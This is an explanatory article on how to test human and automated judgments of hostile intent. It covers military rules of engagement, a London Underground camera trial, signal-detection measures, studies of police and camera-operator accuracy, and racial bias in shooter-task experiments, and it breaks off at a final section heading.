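# Evaluating AI systems that must judge hostile intent from ambiguous behavior

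## What does it mean to judge hostile intent from behavior?

Hostile intent is an aim to harm someone that a person has not yet acted on and that others must infer. Guards, soldiers and police officers make this inference at work. Engineers have built software to help them make it or to make it for them, such as programs that monitor station cameras, score the course of an approaching boat, or search chatbot conversations for signs that a user plans an attack. An intent-recognition system is any automated system whose output people use as a judgment that someone may mean harm. Such systems are difficult to test because the same behavior usually fits several purposes.

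Suppose a man is pacing near the entrance of a railway station on a winter evening with one hand inside his coat. He may be cold, holding his phone while he waits for someone whose train is late, having chest pain, or protecting his wallet in the crowd. He may also be a plain-clothes officer, a pickpocket, someone who has carried a knife since he was robbed last month, or someone about to stab a stranger. The camera over the entrance could record the same half minute of video in each case. Later events would distinguish these cases, but a guard who wants to prevent a stabbing has to decide before then.

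### Object, act, capability and intent

A guard watching this man could ask about an object (is the thing in his coat a knife?), an act (has he hit anyone?), his capability (could he hurt someone from where he stands, with what he has on him?) and his intent (does he mean to?). A better camera or a different angle can show what the object is and whether a punch landed, but even perfect video of the man pacing would not establish what he intends to do.

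Research and marketing often blur these questions. Stelter, Essien and colleagues (2026), in *Police officers' prejudice and distrust towards racialized groups*, gave German police officers and civilians 850 milliseconds to decide whether a man in a street scene held a weapon or a harmless cup or phone. The task is hard because of the time pressure and resembles decisions that officers face, but it is still object recognition. Every picture has a correct answer because the researchers knew what the man was holding, and participants did not have to judge what he intended to do with it.

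A trial in the London Underground set out to detect aggression but ended up detecting a gesture, which is easier to see than intent. Transport for London, the city's transit authority, ran the trial at Willesden Green station from October 2022 to September 2023, according to Big Brother Watch's *London Underground uses AI to monitor commuters’ behaviour in a new trail* (2024). Techdirt's *Transport For London Adds AI To Its Cameras To Bust Fare Jumpers* quotes the authority's report as saying that it was "unable to successfully detect" aggressive acts, in part for lack of training data. Instead, the software issued an alert when someone raised their arms. PoliticsHome's *Test tube* explains that people do raise their arms in violent situations, for example to surrender, but adds that the substitute sometimes produced false positives. Even a correct alert does not tell staff who means harm,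 because a person with raised hands may be the one under threat.

### How military rules draw the line

Armed forces have had to distinguish hostile acts from hostile intent in their rules because their members may shoot in response to either. The United States adopted the current wording of its standing rules of engagement in 2005, and the Department of Defense (2023) released a partly redacted copy after a records request. The rules define a hostile act as an attack or other use of force against the United States, its forces, or other people and property that it has designated. Hostile intent is "the threat of imminent use of force" against the same targets. Both definitions also cover force, or the threat of it, that would keep US forces from their duties. A unit may defend itself against a hostile act or "demonstrated" hostile intent.

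The word "demonstrated" limits the rules to what an observer can see, and the observer must still work out what it means. A man who plans a stabbing but walks through the station like any other commuter has hostile intent without demonstrating it, while a teenager who points a replica pistol at a patrol as a joke demonstrates hostile intent but means no harm. According to the section on air operations, "No list of actions will, in all cases, define hostile intent." The section then lists what commanders should consider before they fire on an aircraft in self-defense: trouble identifying it, the presence of civilian planes, a defector who needs safe passage, a crew that is lost or in distress, and a hijacking. A lost crew, for example, may look threatening without any hostile intent.

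The *Sanremo Handbook on Rules of Engagement* (Cole, Drew and colleagues, 2009), a model text for use by any country, requires both capability and intention for a finding of hostile intent. Its examples of possible signs include aiming a weapon, coming close enough to release one, and illuminating a ship with a targeting laser. It also lists ways to find out more. A patrol boat can hail or signal the other vessel, fire warning shots, or change its own course and speed to see whether the other keeps up an attack profile. These measures produce evidence that watching alone would not. A guard at the station can do the same by asking the pacing man whether he needs help, but most camera software has no equivalent. The responses can also mislead, because the handbook lists a failure to respond as a possible sign of hostile intent, and a skipper with a broken radio also fails to respond.

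Peacekeepers work under a similar rule with an explicit standard of proof. The United Nations (2017) guidelines on the use of force describe hostile intent as the threat of an impending use of force, shown by behavior that appears to prepare for a hostile act. The commander on the scene judges it from one or more of three factors: the threat's capability and preparedness, evidence of an intention to attack, and past events in the mission's area. The commander needs only a "reasonable belief", which is one that a reasonable peacekeeper would hold on the facts known at the time.

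A soldier can reasonably believe that someone is hostile, as the rule requires, and still be wrong. If a soldier shoots a teenager carrying a replica gun, an investigator who asks whether the soldier's belief was reasonable will excuse the shooting, while one who asks whether the teenager meant harm will record an error. Courts and commanders have good reasons to care about reasonableness, but measuring how often a judge of intent is correct requires knowing what the person actually intended.

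Once the proper authority has declared a force hostile, military rules allow troops to attack its members without waiting for a hostile act or a sign of hostile intent. *Rules of Engagement* (2020), a chapter of the US Army's handbook for military lawyers, describes this as a shift in the basis for engagement from conduct to status. The soldier then has to identify members of that force, so software that matches uniforms or vehicle types does a different job from software that scores behavior, even if both display the same "hostile" label.

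The amount of evidence the rules require affects whether people live or die. The US definition of hostile intent states that "imminent does not necessarily mean immediate or instantaneous," and sets no time limit. *Tackling Tough Calls* (2016), from the Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic, argues that this wording is too vague and too broad, and that it contributed to avoidable civilian deaths in Iraq and Afghanistan. It identifies three kinds of operation in which troops frequently judge intent: checkpoint and convoy procedures, searches including night raids, and air strikes. In Afghanistan, these operations killed 2,050 civilians from 2008 through 2013, about 70 percent of the civilian deaths caused by the Afghan government's side and its international allies. Public reports do not show how many of those deaths followed from misread intent, so the error rate is unknown.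 Stricter rules can also put people at risk. Gaston (2017) found that the narrower view of self-defense in most European countries can limit soldiers' ability to respond to ambiguous threats and protect civilians, and quotes a British soldier who saw in it "a much higher risk of guys going home in bodybags."

### The systems that make the judgment

Four kinds of system come up again and again in this field.

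Camera analytics systems process video, often from existing cameras, and send alerts to staff. In the London trial, according to Transport for London, station workers received alerts in real time and decided how to respond.

Airport behavior screening assesses a traveler's demeanor, including signs of stress or evasiveness. Officers do most of the observation, though researchers have also tried sensors that measure pulse, breathing and eye movements. Travelers who stand out get extra questions, a search, or a conversation with the police.

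Military intention recognition uses a craft's position, speed and heading, usually from radar, to estimate what the craft is about to do. A commander may respond with a warning, an interception or a missile.

Chatbot monitoring examines what users type. After a flag, the company may close the user's account. It may also report the user to the police, usually after an employee has reviewed the conversation.

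Military methods turn behavior into a number most explicitly. *Hostile Intent Enumeration using Soft Computing Techniques* (Biswas and Nene, 2014) describes a method that Jeffrey Nickerson and Toshihiko Matsuka patented in 2012. The method draws a zone around whatever needs protection and tracks anyone who enters. It then calculates the person's distance to the target, their distance to other places they might be going, and an index of movement inefficiency, which is the distance they have walked divided by the straight-line distance from where they entered to where they are now. Someone who walks directly to the ticket hall scores 1. If the man at the station has paced for 60 meters and now stands 3 meters from where he came in, he scores 20, and so does a tourist who has walked the same loops looking for the right exit. The method combines such measures into a probability that the person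 will attack, steal or sabotage, and keeps updating it. The user chooses the threshold at which defensive measures begin.

Biswas and Nene object that formulas of this kind depend on someone's fixed assumptions about how attackers move. In a second paper, *Hostile Intent Identification by Movement Pattern Analysis* (2015), they trained a small neural network on the coordinates of every object in view, so that it would learn the patterns from past attacks. For each object, it returns a number between 0 and 1, which they call its probability of hostility. They tried it in a simulated maritime radar picture with five objects and 494 recorded scenes, and it classified every test scene correctly. This is weak evidence that it would work on real boats, because the attacks were simulated and the system recognized patterns that resembled those in its training data. The paper's procedure also copies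 each scene in every possible numbering of the objects, which makes 120 copies for five objects, and then splits the data at random into training and test sets. If they followed this procedure as written, almost every test scene would have had renumbered copies in the training set.

### How to score a judge of intent

A tester scores a judge's answers against the ground truth, which is the correct answer for each case. When a case can be either hostile or harmless, there are four possible outcomes. Flagging a hostile case is a hit, and letting it pass is a miss. Flagging a harmless case is a false alarm, and letting it pass is a correct rejection. The hit rate is the share of hostile cases that the judge flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that the judge flags. The two rates have different denominators, so their sum has no fixed value.

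Imagine that testers show two guards the same 200 recordings of people outside stations. In 100 of them the person went on to attack someone, and in the other 100 nothing happened. The recordings stop before the outcome, and the guards say which people they would have stopped.

| | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Correct rejections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guard A | 84 | 16 | 50 | 50 |
| Guard B | 50 | 50 | 16 | 84 |

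A guard's hit rate alone does not show how well the guard recognizes hostile intent. Guard A stops 84 percent of attackers but also half of the harmless people, while Guard B stops half of the attackers and few harmless people. Signal detection theory can show whether one guard is better at telling attackers from harmless people, or whether they are equally good and differ only in how readily they stop someone. Engineers developed the theory for radar, and psychologists later applied it to human judgment.

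The theory assumes that each case gives the judge some amount of evidence of hostility. Across harmless people, the amounts form a bell curve. Across hostile people, they form a second bell curve of the same width, shifted toward more evidence. The curves overlap because some harmless people look alarming and some attackers look calm. The judge raises the alarm whenever the evidence exceeds a threshold. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the centers of the two curves, in standard deviations. It measures how well the judge separates hostile from harmless cases, wherever the threshold lies.

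Two rates are enough to calculate it:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z takes a share and gives the point on a standard bell curve, with center 0 and standard deviation 1, that has that share of the area under the curve to its left. Half the area lies to the left of 0, so z(0.50) = 0. About 84 percent lies to the left of 1, so z(0.84) is about 1, and by symmetry z(0.16) is about −1.

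The formula for d′ follows from the picture. If the harmless curve is centered at 0 and the threshold is t, the false-alarm rate is the area under the harmless curve to the right of t, so t = −z(false-alarm rate). The hostile curve is centered at d′, and the hit rate is the area under it to the right of t, so t = d′ − z(hit rate). Setting the two expressions for t equal gives d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate).

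The result is 1 − 0 = 1 for guard A and 0 − (−1) = 1 for guard B, so the guards are equally good at telling attackers from everyone else and differ only in caution. Guard A's threshold sits at 0, where the typical harmless person falls, and guard B's sits at 1, where the typical attacker falls. If guard A demanded more evidence, that guard's record would look like guard B's. A guard with 84 percent hits and 16 percent false alarms would be better than both, with a d′ of 2.

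Changing the threshold cannot make up for a low d′. A judge with a d′ of 1 who catches 98 percent of attackers will also stop about 85 percent of harmless people. A hit rate is therefore useless to a buyer without a false-alarm rate, since a program that flags every passer-by has a hit rate of 100 percent and a d′ of zero.

d′ has two weaknesses that tend to appear in tests of intent. If the evidence from attackers varies more widely than the evidence from harmless people, the calculated d′ changes with the threshold, so testers do better to measure hit and false-alarm rates at many thresholds. The formula also fails for a perfect score, because z(1) is infinite. Testers commonly get around this by adding half a flagged case and half an unflagged one to each group, but with few hostile cases the correction determines the result. After the correction, a judge who flags 100 out of 100 attackers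 gets a z of about 2.6 for the hit rate, while a judge who flags 5 out of 5 gets about 1.4.

A test can differ from real use in its base rate, the share of hostile cases among all the cases a system sees. The base rate was one half in the guards' test and is close to zero at any real station. It does not affect d′, but it does affect precision, the share of alarms that concern truly hostile cases. Distribution shift is a difference between the cases used to build or test a system and those it meets in use. The Willesden Green trial had both problems. Its cameras could in theory spot guns and knives, and a police officer reportedly brought firearms to the station so that the software could learn what they look like. PoliticsHome reports that no real incident occurred during the trial against which anyone could check the software. Without an armed attacker, there were no hits or misses from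 which to calculate a hit rate. The only guns known to have been in front of the cameras were ones the officer had brought to be seen, and these look different from a hand inside a coat.

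## How accurately do people recognize hostile intent?

The Willesden Green trial could not measure hit rates, but psychologists who study threat perception can, because they use recordings whose outcomes they already know. Some collect street-camera footage of events that led to a fight or a theft, stop it just before the crime, mix it with harmless footage and ask viewers what will happen next. Others film actors, some of whom are hiding a weapon.

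Adiarte, Carbon and colleagues (2025), in *The critical role of threat detection and movement behavior assessment*, searched five databases for experiments that tested police, soldiers or security staff on moving images of an immediate threat. Of 14,812 records, only four studies qualified, though several experiments with camera operators that were not included also seem to fit the criteria. They conclude that most participants performed at chance level and that trained staff did little better than laypeople. The exception was a study in which, by their account, police officers scored 55.7 percent at recognizing criminal intent, compared with 49.6 percent for the public.

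### Predicting a crime from camera footage

In *Predicting criminal incidents on the basis of non-verbal behaviour* (2015), Crundall and Eyre-Jackson showed 20 silent clips from cameras in Nottingham to 30 police officers and 30 members of the public. Ten clips ended immediately before a real crime, such as an assault or a theft. The other ten had similar settings but no crime, and some came from the same recordings before the troublemakers arrived. After each clip, viewers said whether a crime was about to happen, then chose the most likely crime from a list of four, even if they expected none.

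The officers chose the right crime for 55.7 percent of the crime clips, and the public did so for 49.6 percent. The paper includes no chance level, but a blind guess among four options would be right 25 percent of the time. Both groups did much better, perhaps partly because some clips made some options unlikely. For example, a person alone on the screen is unlikely to be about to punch someone.

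When judging whether a crime was coming, officers and the public together recognized 73 percent of the crime clips and 65 percent of the harmless ones. Treated as a single judge, they had a hit rate of 73 percent and a false-alarm rate of 35 percent, which gives a d′ of about 1, the same as for the two imaginary guards. Officers recognized more of the crime clips than the public did, but they also had a clearly lower threshold for answering "crime" on any clip, and their overall sensitivity was not clearly higher.

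Half of the viewers saw the last frame frozen on the screen for three seconds, and the other half saw the screen go black. With the black screen, the officers appeared more sensitive than the public, which hints at real expertise, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.078). Crundall and Eyre-Jackson suggest that experts look at the right place at the right moment, and that a frozen picture gives novices time to catch up. With about 15 officers in each condition, the experiment was too small to establish whether the officers' advantage was real.

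An earlier experiment with more participants used frozen endings and found no advantage for professionals. Troscianko, Holmes and colleagues (*What happens next?*, 2004) showed 100 scenes from British cities to 50 professional camera operators and 50 untrained students. Eighteen scenes led to fights or vandalism, 18 closely matched scenes did not, and 64 were neutral. Viewers could tell the crime scenes from the matched ones, and gestures and body position helped them most. According to Crundall and Eyre-Jackson, the operators classified 69.5 percent of the crime and matched scenes correctly, and the students 72 percent. Here too, the operators were more likely than the students to predict a crime. However, most of the operators were men, and a follow-up experiment left open the possibility that women do better at this task. If they do, the difference could have hidden a benefit of experience.

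Grant and Williams (2011), in *The importance of perceiving social contexts when predicting crime and antisocial behaviour*, tested 12 operators and 12 novices on 24 clips, half of which led to an antisocial act. The operators got 55.5 percent right and the novices 46.5 percent. This is the largest gap in the operators' favor among these studies, but with so few people it was not statistically significant, and 55.5 percent is not far above the 50 percent expected from guessing.

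The lower threshold of police officers and operators has at least two possible explanations. They see more crime than other people and may come to expect it. They may also have learned that missing an attack is worse than checking on someone harmless, which would make a low threshold sensible for their job. The lower threshold still means that more innocent people get stopped, and the extra stops may affect some racial groups more than others.

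### What experienced operators look at

*Patterns of saliency and semantic features distinguish gaze of expert and novice* (Peng, Burling and colleagues, 2024) describes the most carefully matched clips. From more than 800 hours of British street-camera footage, research assistants picked nine clips that led to physical aggression. They then found nine confrontations that did not turn violent, nine scenes of playful behavior and nine neutral scenes, matched for location, time of day and number of people. Each clip lasts 16 seconds, and the fight clips stop before the violence starts. Because of the playful and confrontational clips, a viewer cannot do well just by answering "violence" whenever people get close to each other or excited.

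Eleven working camera operators and ten novices watched all 36 clips while a device tracked their eyes. They rated from 1 to 6 how likely each clip was to end in violence. The operators had watched camera footage for an average of roughly 10,000 hours, but only four had received formal training in spotting suspicious behavior, mostly from colleagues.

Peng and colleagues used computer models to analyze the part of the picture that each person was looking at. The operators looked more at faces and clothing, while color and texture seemed to distract the novices. The operators were also slightly more alike in what they looked at. On the measure that captured objects, the average correlation was 0.69 between two operators and 0.67 between two novices. A classifier using the same measure told operators from novices 67 to 74 percent of the time, depending on the type of clip. These figures are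 somewhat inflated because the researchers took the best result from several time windows in each clip.

Experienced operators seem to predict better than novices on these clips. Peng and colleagues report that operators were more sensitive to harmful intent in an earlier study with the same material, *Experience in judging intent to harm modulates parahippocampal activity* (Petrini and colleagues, 2014). Petrini and colleagues scanned the brains of 15 operators and 15 novices as they judged whether each clip would end in violence. The operators showed less activity in the parahippocampal gyrus, a region deep in the temporal lobe. Peng and colleagues read this as a possible sign of efficiency, but lower activity does not show that a judgment is correct. The evidence for the operators' advantage comes from only nine fights, and Peng and colleagues describe the wider research on operators and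 novices as mixed.

Accurate viewers may differ from others in how they read a social situation. In Grant and Williams's experiment, people who predicted well tended to look at the head of someone who was alone and at the bodies of people who were interacting. They could also tell which people in a scene belonged together, so they noticed when someone broke the normal rules of behavior toward a group.

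Operators also agree with one another more than novices do, though this doesn't show that they are more accurate. In *Suspiciousness perception in dynamic scenes* (Howard, Troscianko and colleagues, 2013), 11 operators from Manchester's control room and 33 students watched one-minute clips from ten of the city's cameras and pushed a joystick further forward the more suspicious the scene looked. Both groups gave about the same average rating on the 40 clips they had in common. The operators looked at the same part of the picture as one another more often than the students did, and their ratings at any moment were closer together. The comparison of ratings may exaggerate the difference in agreement, because the researchers measured agreement by the range of ratings, and 33 people will usually span a wider range than 11 even if they agree equally well.

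None of this evidence could show who was right. Howard and colleagues write that there can be no objectively "correct" rating, since people may reasonably disagree about whether someone loitering in a car park at night is suspicious. Eleven operators who share a control room may agree because they learned the same skill or because they picked up the same habits, and their agreement doesn't show which.

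Teaching people where to look does not necessarily make them more accurate. Li and Cui (2026), in *Cognitive decision-making in police use of force*, reviewed 15 eye-tracking studies of decisions about force. Training made officers' gaze more efficient and their responses faster, but had limited effects on the accuracy of experienced officers.

### Finding a hidden weapon

Concealment experiments test whether someone's movements reveal a hidden object. Dawn Sweet, Christian Meissner and Dominick Atkinson ran three, which Iowa State University described in *Detecting a concealed weapon or threat is not easy* (2017). The table combines that account with the sample sizes and results given by Adiarte and colleagues.

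| Question about the video | Officers | Students | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this man, who is walking into a courthouse, carrying a gun? | 51 | 56 | Slightly better than chance |
| Is one of these three men hiding a device in his backpack, and if so, which? | 49 | 55 | 73% right on whether, 44% right on which man |
| Which of these two men is hiding the device? | 55 | 49 | 50% right, which is exactly chance |

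Officers and students did about equally well in all three experiments. In the courthouse videos, both groups were better at recognizing when the man had no gun than when he had one. In the second experiment, 44 percent accuracy was a small improvement over the one-third expected from guessing among three men.

The third experiment is the cleanest test because viewers knew that one of the two men had the device and had to pick him, so their threshold for suspicion did not affect the score. In a choice between two, d′ is the square root of 2 multiplied by z(share correct), which gives 0 at 50 percent correct. Even at 53 percent, the upper end of the study's margin of error, d′ would be only about 0.1. Less experienced officers were more accurate than their senior colleagues, which the researchers attribute to biases that officers acquire on the job.

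Sweet, Quigley-Mcbride and colleagues (2023) looked for the reason in a later analysis, *Perceptions of Movement Patterns and Concealment Detection in Naive Observers*. They pooled three experiments using a "lens model", which compares the cues that actually accompany concealment with the cues that viewers rely on. Viewers can fail because they use the wrong cues or because there are no good cues to use. According to Adiarte and colleagues, the results suggest that a few reliable cues can barely separate people who are hiding something from people who are not. In one of the experiments, 50 officers scored 0.19 on average and 70 students scored 0.51. The gap is less than two standard errors, so the students' lead could be due to chance, but the officers showed no sign of an advantage.

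In the United States, police may briefly stop and search people on suspicion if they can describe what made them suspicious. In *Police Officers’ (In)ability to Detect Concealed Objects*, Quigley-McBride argues that training officers to look for suspicious behaviors is misguided, because there is no evidence that anyone can detect concealment by watching from a distance.

Adiarte and colleagues describe a 2008 experiment by Anastassia Blechko and colleagues in which eight camera operators and eight laypeople watched actors who were hiding either a gun or a bottle. The two groups did not differ significantly. With eight people in each group, only a very large difference would have been significant, so the study provides little evidence about whether operators and laypeople differ.

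These experiments test how well people detect objects rather than intent. The actors had no plan to hurt anyone, so they lacked whatever fear or anger a real attacker might show.

### Lies and hostile intent

Psychologists have studied lie detection far more than threat detection. Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, pooled the results of earlier experiments and found that people correctly classify about 54 percent of statements as true or false, compared with 50 percent for guessing. For a judge who does equally well on lies and truths, that means a hit rate of 54 percent, a false-alarm rate of 46 percent and a d′ of 0.2, which is one fifth the d′ of the imaginary guards A and B.

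One difficulty is that liars behave much like honest people. *Research on Non-verbal Signs of Lies and Deceit* reviews decades of studies and concludes that none of the popular non-verbal signs of lying is reliable. Looking for nervousness can make judgments less accurate. *Unraveling the Misconception About Deception and Nervous Behavior* describes an experiment in which smugglers seemed less nervous than non-smugglers. Observers who said they had paid attention to nervous behavior told liars from truth-tellers 39.2 percent of the time, well below chance.

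Scores also depend heavily on who is being judged. In the experiment reported in *It's the deceiver, not the receiver*, people got 45.4 percent of judgments right. On a scale where 1 means perfect consistency, the judges' ability scored 0.15, so someone who did well on one video was hardly more likely to do well on the next. How easy each speaker was to read scored 0.94. Bond and DePaulo had found the same pattern. If threat perception works similarly, scores on a test with nine fights may depend more on the nine groups of people shown than on the viewers, and a comparison between a person and a machine could come out differently with other clips.

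Deception differs from hostile intent. Someone who lies has already made a false statement, which an investigator can often check, whereas someone with hostile intent may still abandon the plan. A traveler who lies about a bottle of whisky in his suitcase means no harm, and an attacker who walks silently through a station has not lied to anyone. Some people openly state their violent plans.

Fradera (2016), in *Trained police can spot bag thieves before they commit a crime*, gives a reason why intent might be easier to detect than lies. In a police interview, guilty and innocent people are both trying to seem honest. In an airport hall, a thief is tense and trying to look normal, while the other travelers are not trying to make any impression.

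### Do experts need more time and context?

Defenders of expert judgment can object that short clips leave out information experts rely on. A station guard knows the place, sees people arrive, watches them for longer than 16 seconds, and can walk over and talk to them. The officers in Crundall and Eyre-Jackson's experiment had never seen the streets in the clips.

The best evidence for this objection comes from *'Who's the Thief?'* (Koller, Wetter and Hofer, 2015), the study that Fradera describes. Its 315 participants watched real camera footage of thefts at an international airport. They included students, police recruits, police officers and criminal investigators. Each of the 12 clips showed one to three thieves among 20 to 100 bystanders and was split into three parts of roughly one to two and a half minutes each. After each part, participants could name up to three suspects.

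All the groups improved as they saw more of the footage. Officers and investigators did better than the others in every part and were the only ones who beat chance after the first part. Investigators did best, which Koller and colleagues attribute to their knowledge of how thieves work. The students named too few people, while the recruits accused many innocent ones. These results are much stronger evidence of expertise than the street-crime studies provide, and they suggest that longer footage and specific knowledge both help.

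The officers' ability to spot bag thieves does not show that they could spot a man about to stab a stranger. Bag thieves are common enough for investigators to learn their methods, but attackers may have no shared method to learn. Every clip contained at least one thief, so the study did not measure how many travelers the officers would have accused on a day without any.

More time with people does not always make their behavior easier to predict. In *Defectors Cannot Be Detected during “Small Talk” with Strangers*, Manson, Gervais and Kline (2013) had 105 students talk in groups of three for ten minutes, then gave them a surprise game. Each player could keep three dollars or pass them to another player, who would receive double. The players could not predict who had kept the money. However, keeping three dollars is very different from violence, and since nobody knew about the game during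 the conversation, there was no plan to detect.

Questioning people may reveal more about their intent than watching them for longer. Meissner argues that an officer who talks to someone behaving oddly will often learn that the cause is innocent. Pressure may also make hostile and innocent people easier to tell apart. *Telling friend from foe* reports an experiment in which observers distinguished the two more accurately when the people they were judging had a demanding mental task and saw a strong cue that someone might expose them. A patrol boat applies similar pressure when it hails an unknown vessel and watches how it responds.

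Judging a live encounter also demands more than judging a clip, because the observer may have to talk to the people involved. *Inattentional blindness for a gun during a simulated police vehicle stop* reports that only 52.6 percent of participants, who included police trainees and experienced officers, noticed a gun in plain view on the dashboard while they were talking to the driver. None of these experiments let experts watch a familiar place for a whole shift and question people, so the value of full context remains unmeasured.

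### Structured threat assessment

Threat assessment teams have the most context. They investigate a particular person who has already caused concern, using information from several sources, sometimes gathered over a long period. One tool is the Terrorist Radicalization Assessment Protocol (TRAP-18), which guides assessors through 18 indicators that someone may be planning an attack alone. Assessors weigh what the person has done and said, whereas a guard would have to judge from a few seconds of movement.

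Adiarte and colleagues write that TRAP-18 has shown strong reliability (different assessors rate the same person similarly) and predictive validity (the ratings match what people later do). However, one of the two studies they cite for this, by Challacombe and Lucas, is described in its title as an exploratory test of "postdicting" violence, which means applying the indicators to past cases.

Hostile intent is easier to recognize after an attack than before it. Investigators search the attacker's home and messages and interview friends, so they have facts that no team could have had beforehand. Even a fair comparison of past attackers with peaceful people would not show how many people with the same indicators today will never attack anyone. To learn that, researchers would have to rate people before the outcome and follow them for years, and any team that took a high rating seriously would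 try to prevent the attack it predicted.

TRAP-18 also needs time and data that a guard or patrol officer lacks. Adiarte and colleagues point out that the information comes from different organizations and is often fragmented, which limits its use when a threat is imminent. TRAP-18 does not cover how a person moves in the moments before an attack. It could help the police decide whom to investigate, but it would not help a guard judge whether a stranger pacing near the entrance is a threat.

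Professional experience by itself may contribute little to judgments of hostile intent. *Assessing threats of violence* compared 44 threat assessment professionals with 44 students and 45 laypeople, who rated how much different pieces of information in three fictitious cases added to the risk of violence. The three groups' ratings were "strikingly similar", but there were no real outcomes to check them against. If the similarity holds in real cases, a threat assessment team's main strength is the information it collects, and a layperson with the same file might judge the risk about as well.

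## Which errors are systematic, and do machines learn them?

In the experiments with street-camera clips, police officers and camera operators predicted crimes more readily than other viewers did, even when the clip was harmless. Random errors tend to cancel out over many judgments, but systematic errors like this one lean the same way and fall on the same people repeatedly. The systematic error that psychologists have studied most concerns race. They have tested whether people see a weapon or a threat more readily when the person in front of them is Black or, in Europe, looks Arab. This matters for software because many intent-recognition systems learn from labels that people supplied.

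### The first-person shooter task

In 1999, four New York police officers ordered Amadou Diallo, an unarmed 22-year-old West African immigrant, not to move. He reached into his pocket, and they fired 41 shots and killed him. In *The Police Officer's Dilemma* (2002), Correll, Park and colleagues asked whether officers would have acted differently toward a White man, and built a simple video game to study the question.

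Each round begins with one to four empty scenes, such as a park or a station, each shown for half a second to a second. A young man then appears in the last scene, holding either a gun or a harmless object (a can, a camera, a phone or a wallet). The player presses "shoot" if he has a gun and "don't shoot" if he does not. Ten Black and ten White men appear four times each, twice armed and twice unarmed, so race does not predict what a man is holding. Shooting an armed man earns 10 points and not shooting an unarmed one earns 5. Shooting an unarmed man loses 20 points and not shooting an armed one loses 40. The player must answer within 850 milliseconds or, in a harder version, 630.

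| | White men | Black men |
|---|---|---|
| 850 ms: average time to shoot an armed man | 554 ms | 544 ms |
| 850 ms: average time to decide not to shoot an unarmed man | 623 ms | 634 ms |
| 630 ms: armed men not shot | 12% | 7% |
| 630 ms: unarmed men shot | 12% | 16% |

With the longer deadline, the students who played made few mistakes, and race affected mainly their speed, but with the shorter deadline it affected their errors. They told guns from other objects about equally well whether the man was White (d′ = 2.47) or Black (d′ = 2.48), but their threshold for shooting was about a quarter of a standard deviation lower for Black men.

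The result for unarmed men is less secure than the one for armed men. Correll and colleagues set aside six pictures that caused unusually many errors, including one of an unarmed Black man whom more than 90 percent of players shot. In one of the six, a stripe on a man's shorts looked like a gun. When they included the six pictures again, the difference in false alarms was no longer statistically significant, but the difference in misses was.

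Further experiments in the same paper suggest that the bias does not require personal hostility. Its size varied with how strongly players believed that American culture stereotypes Black people as violent, but not with their own racial prejudice. In a community sample, Black and White players showed equal bias.

Yara Mekawi and Konrad Bresin pooled 42 studies of this kind in 2015. According to Pacific Standard's *Many Are Quicker to Shoot If the Target Is Black*, they found that participants shot armed Black targets faster than armed White ones, were slower to decide not to shoot unarmed Black targets, and had a lower threshold for shooting Black targets. Participants' agreement with racial stereotypes only weakly predicted the difference in speed.

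The bias also appears outside the United States and with other groups. Stelter and colleagues gave the 850-millisecond version, with Arab and White men, to 208 German police officers and 237 civilians. Both groups showed a similar degree of bias. When rating portraits, the officers trusted Arab faces less than the civilians did, and this distrust was associated with bad experiences with Arab people. The civilians were a convenience sample from a university's participant pool and included far more women than the police sample, so the comparison between the groups is less reliable than the figures for each.

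### A head start or a slanted reading

A lower threshold is only one possible explanation for these errors. In an NPR interview carried by Missouri radio station KBIA (2015), Mekawi described participants as "more trigger-happy" toward Black targets, which suggests that they lean toward shooting before they have looked at the object. They might instead have no such leaning but see the object differently. Hit and false-alarm rates alone are not enough to distinguish these explanations, but response times help.

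*How race affects evidence accumulation during the decision to shoot* (Pleskac, Cesario and Johnson, 2017) models a player's decision as a running total of noisy evidence. Each piece of evidence moves the total toward "shoot" or "don't shoot", and when the total reaches the limit on either side, the player presses the matching button. The model estimates where the total starts, how fast the evidence moves it, how far apart the limits are, and how much time goes to seeing the picture and pressing the button. Race could shift the starting point toward "shoot", or it could change how the player reads the evidence.

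A small calculation shows why the difference matters. Let *a* be the distance between the limits, *s* the height of the starting point above the lower limit, and *v* the average speed at which evidence from a harmless object moves the total toward "don't shoot". The formula that Henrich and Klauer (2026), in *Modeling truncated and censored data with the diffusion model in Stan*, give for the model then reduces to:

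false-alarm rate = (e^(2vs) − 1) / (e^(2va) − 1)

The table compares three players whose limits are 1 apart. The first starts halfway between the limits and has a speed of 2. The second has the same speed but starts 0.1 closer to "shoot". The third starts halfway but reads the evidence a quarter more weakly, at a speed of 1.5. The last column shows what happens when all three demand more evidence by setting their limits twice as far apart.

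| | False alarms, limits 1 apart | False alarms, limits 2 apart |
|---|---|---|
| No bias | 12% | 1.8% |
| Head start of 0.1 toward "shoot" | 19% | 2.7% |
| Evidence read a quarter more weakly | 18% | 4.7% |

Under time pressure, the two biased players look almost the same. When they collect more evidence, the head start adds less than one percentage point to the false-alarm rate. The slanted reading adds about three, because it affects each new piece of evidence too. Advice to slow down would therefore help the player with the head start much more than the other.

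Pleskac and colleagues fitted the model to four experiments with 318 White students. They found no sign that players started closer to "shoot" for Black men, and in one experiment players started slightly closer to "don't shoot". Race did affect how players read the evidence. Overall, a gun moved the total toward "shoot" faster when a Black man held it. The combined estimate for harmless objects was smaller and uncertain, though two of the four experiments showed an effect. Players also tended to set their limits slightly further apart for Black men, perhaps because they were trying to control their prejudice.

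In the first of the four experiments, players shot fewer unarmed Black men than unarmed White men. The errors alone would have suggested a reversed bias or none, but in the model, evidence still built up faster when the man holding a gun was Black. When Pleskac and colleagues tested their method on simulated data with a known cause, it identified that cause more than 92 percent of the time.

The data cannot show whether players treated race itself as evidence or judged the same object by a laxer standard when a Black man held it. Deadlines also cut off the slowest answers, which distorts the estimates unless researchers allow for it. Henrich and Klauer note that many do not, although Pleskac and colleagues did where late answers were missing. Brain imaging offers some independent support. Shea (2025) describes work by the psychologist Jon Freeman in which people often mistook everyday objects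 for weapons when they also saw a Black man's face, and the mistakes did not arise in the brain regions responsible for deliberate decisions.

A camera system that scores people for hostile intent can add a fixed amount to the score of everyone in one group, which a tester can find and subtract. It can also learn to read the same pacing as more hostile in one group. In that case, the gap may grow as the system watches for longer, and its builders would have to retrain it. Scoring the same clips after five, ten and twenty seconds would help a tester tell these faults apart.

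### Do these errors predict real shootings?

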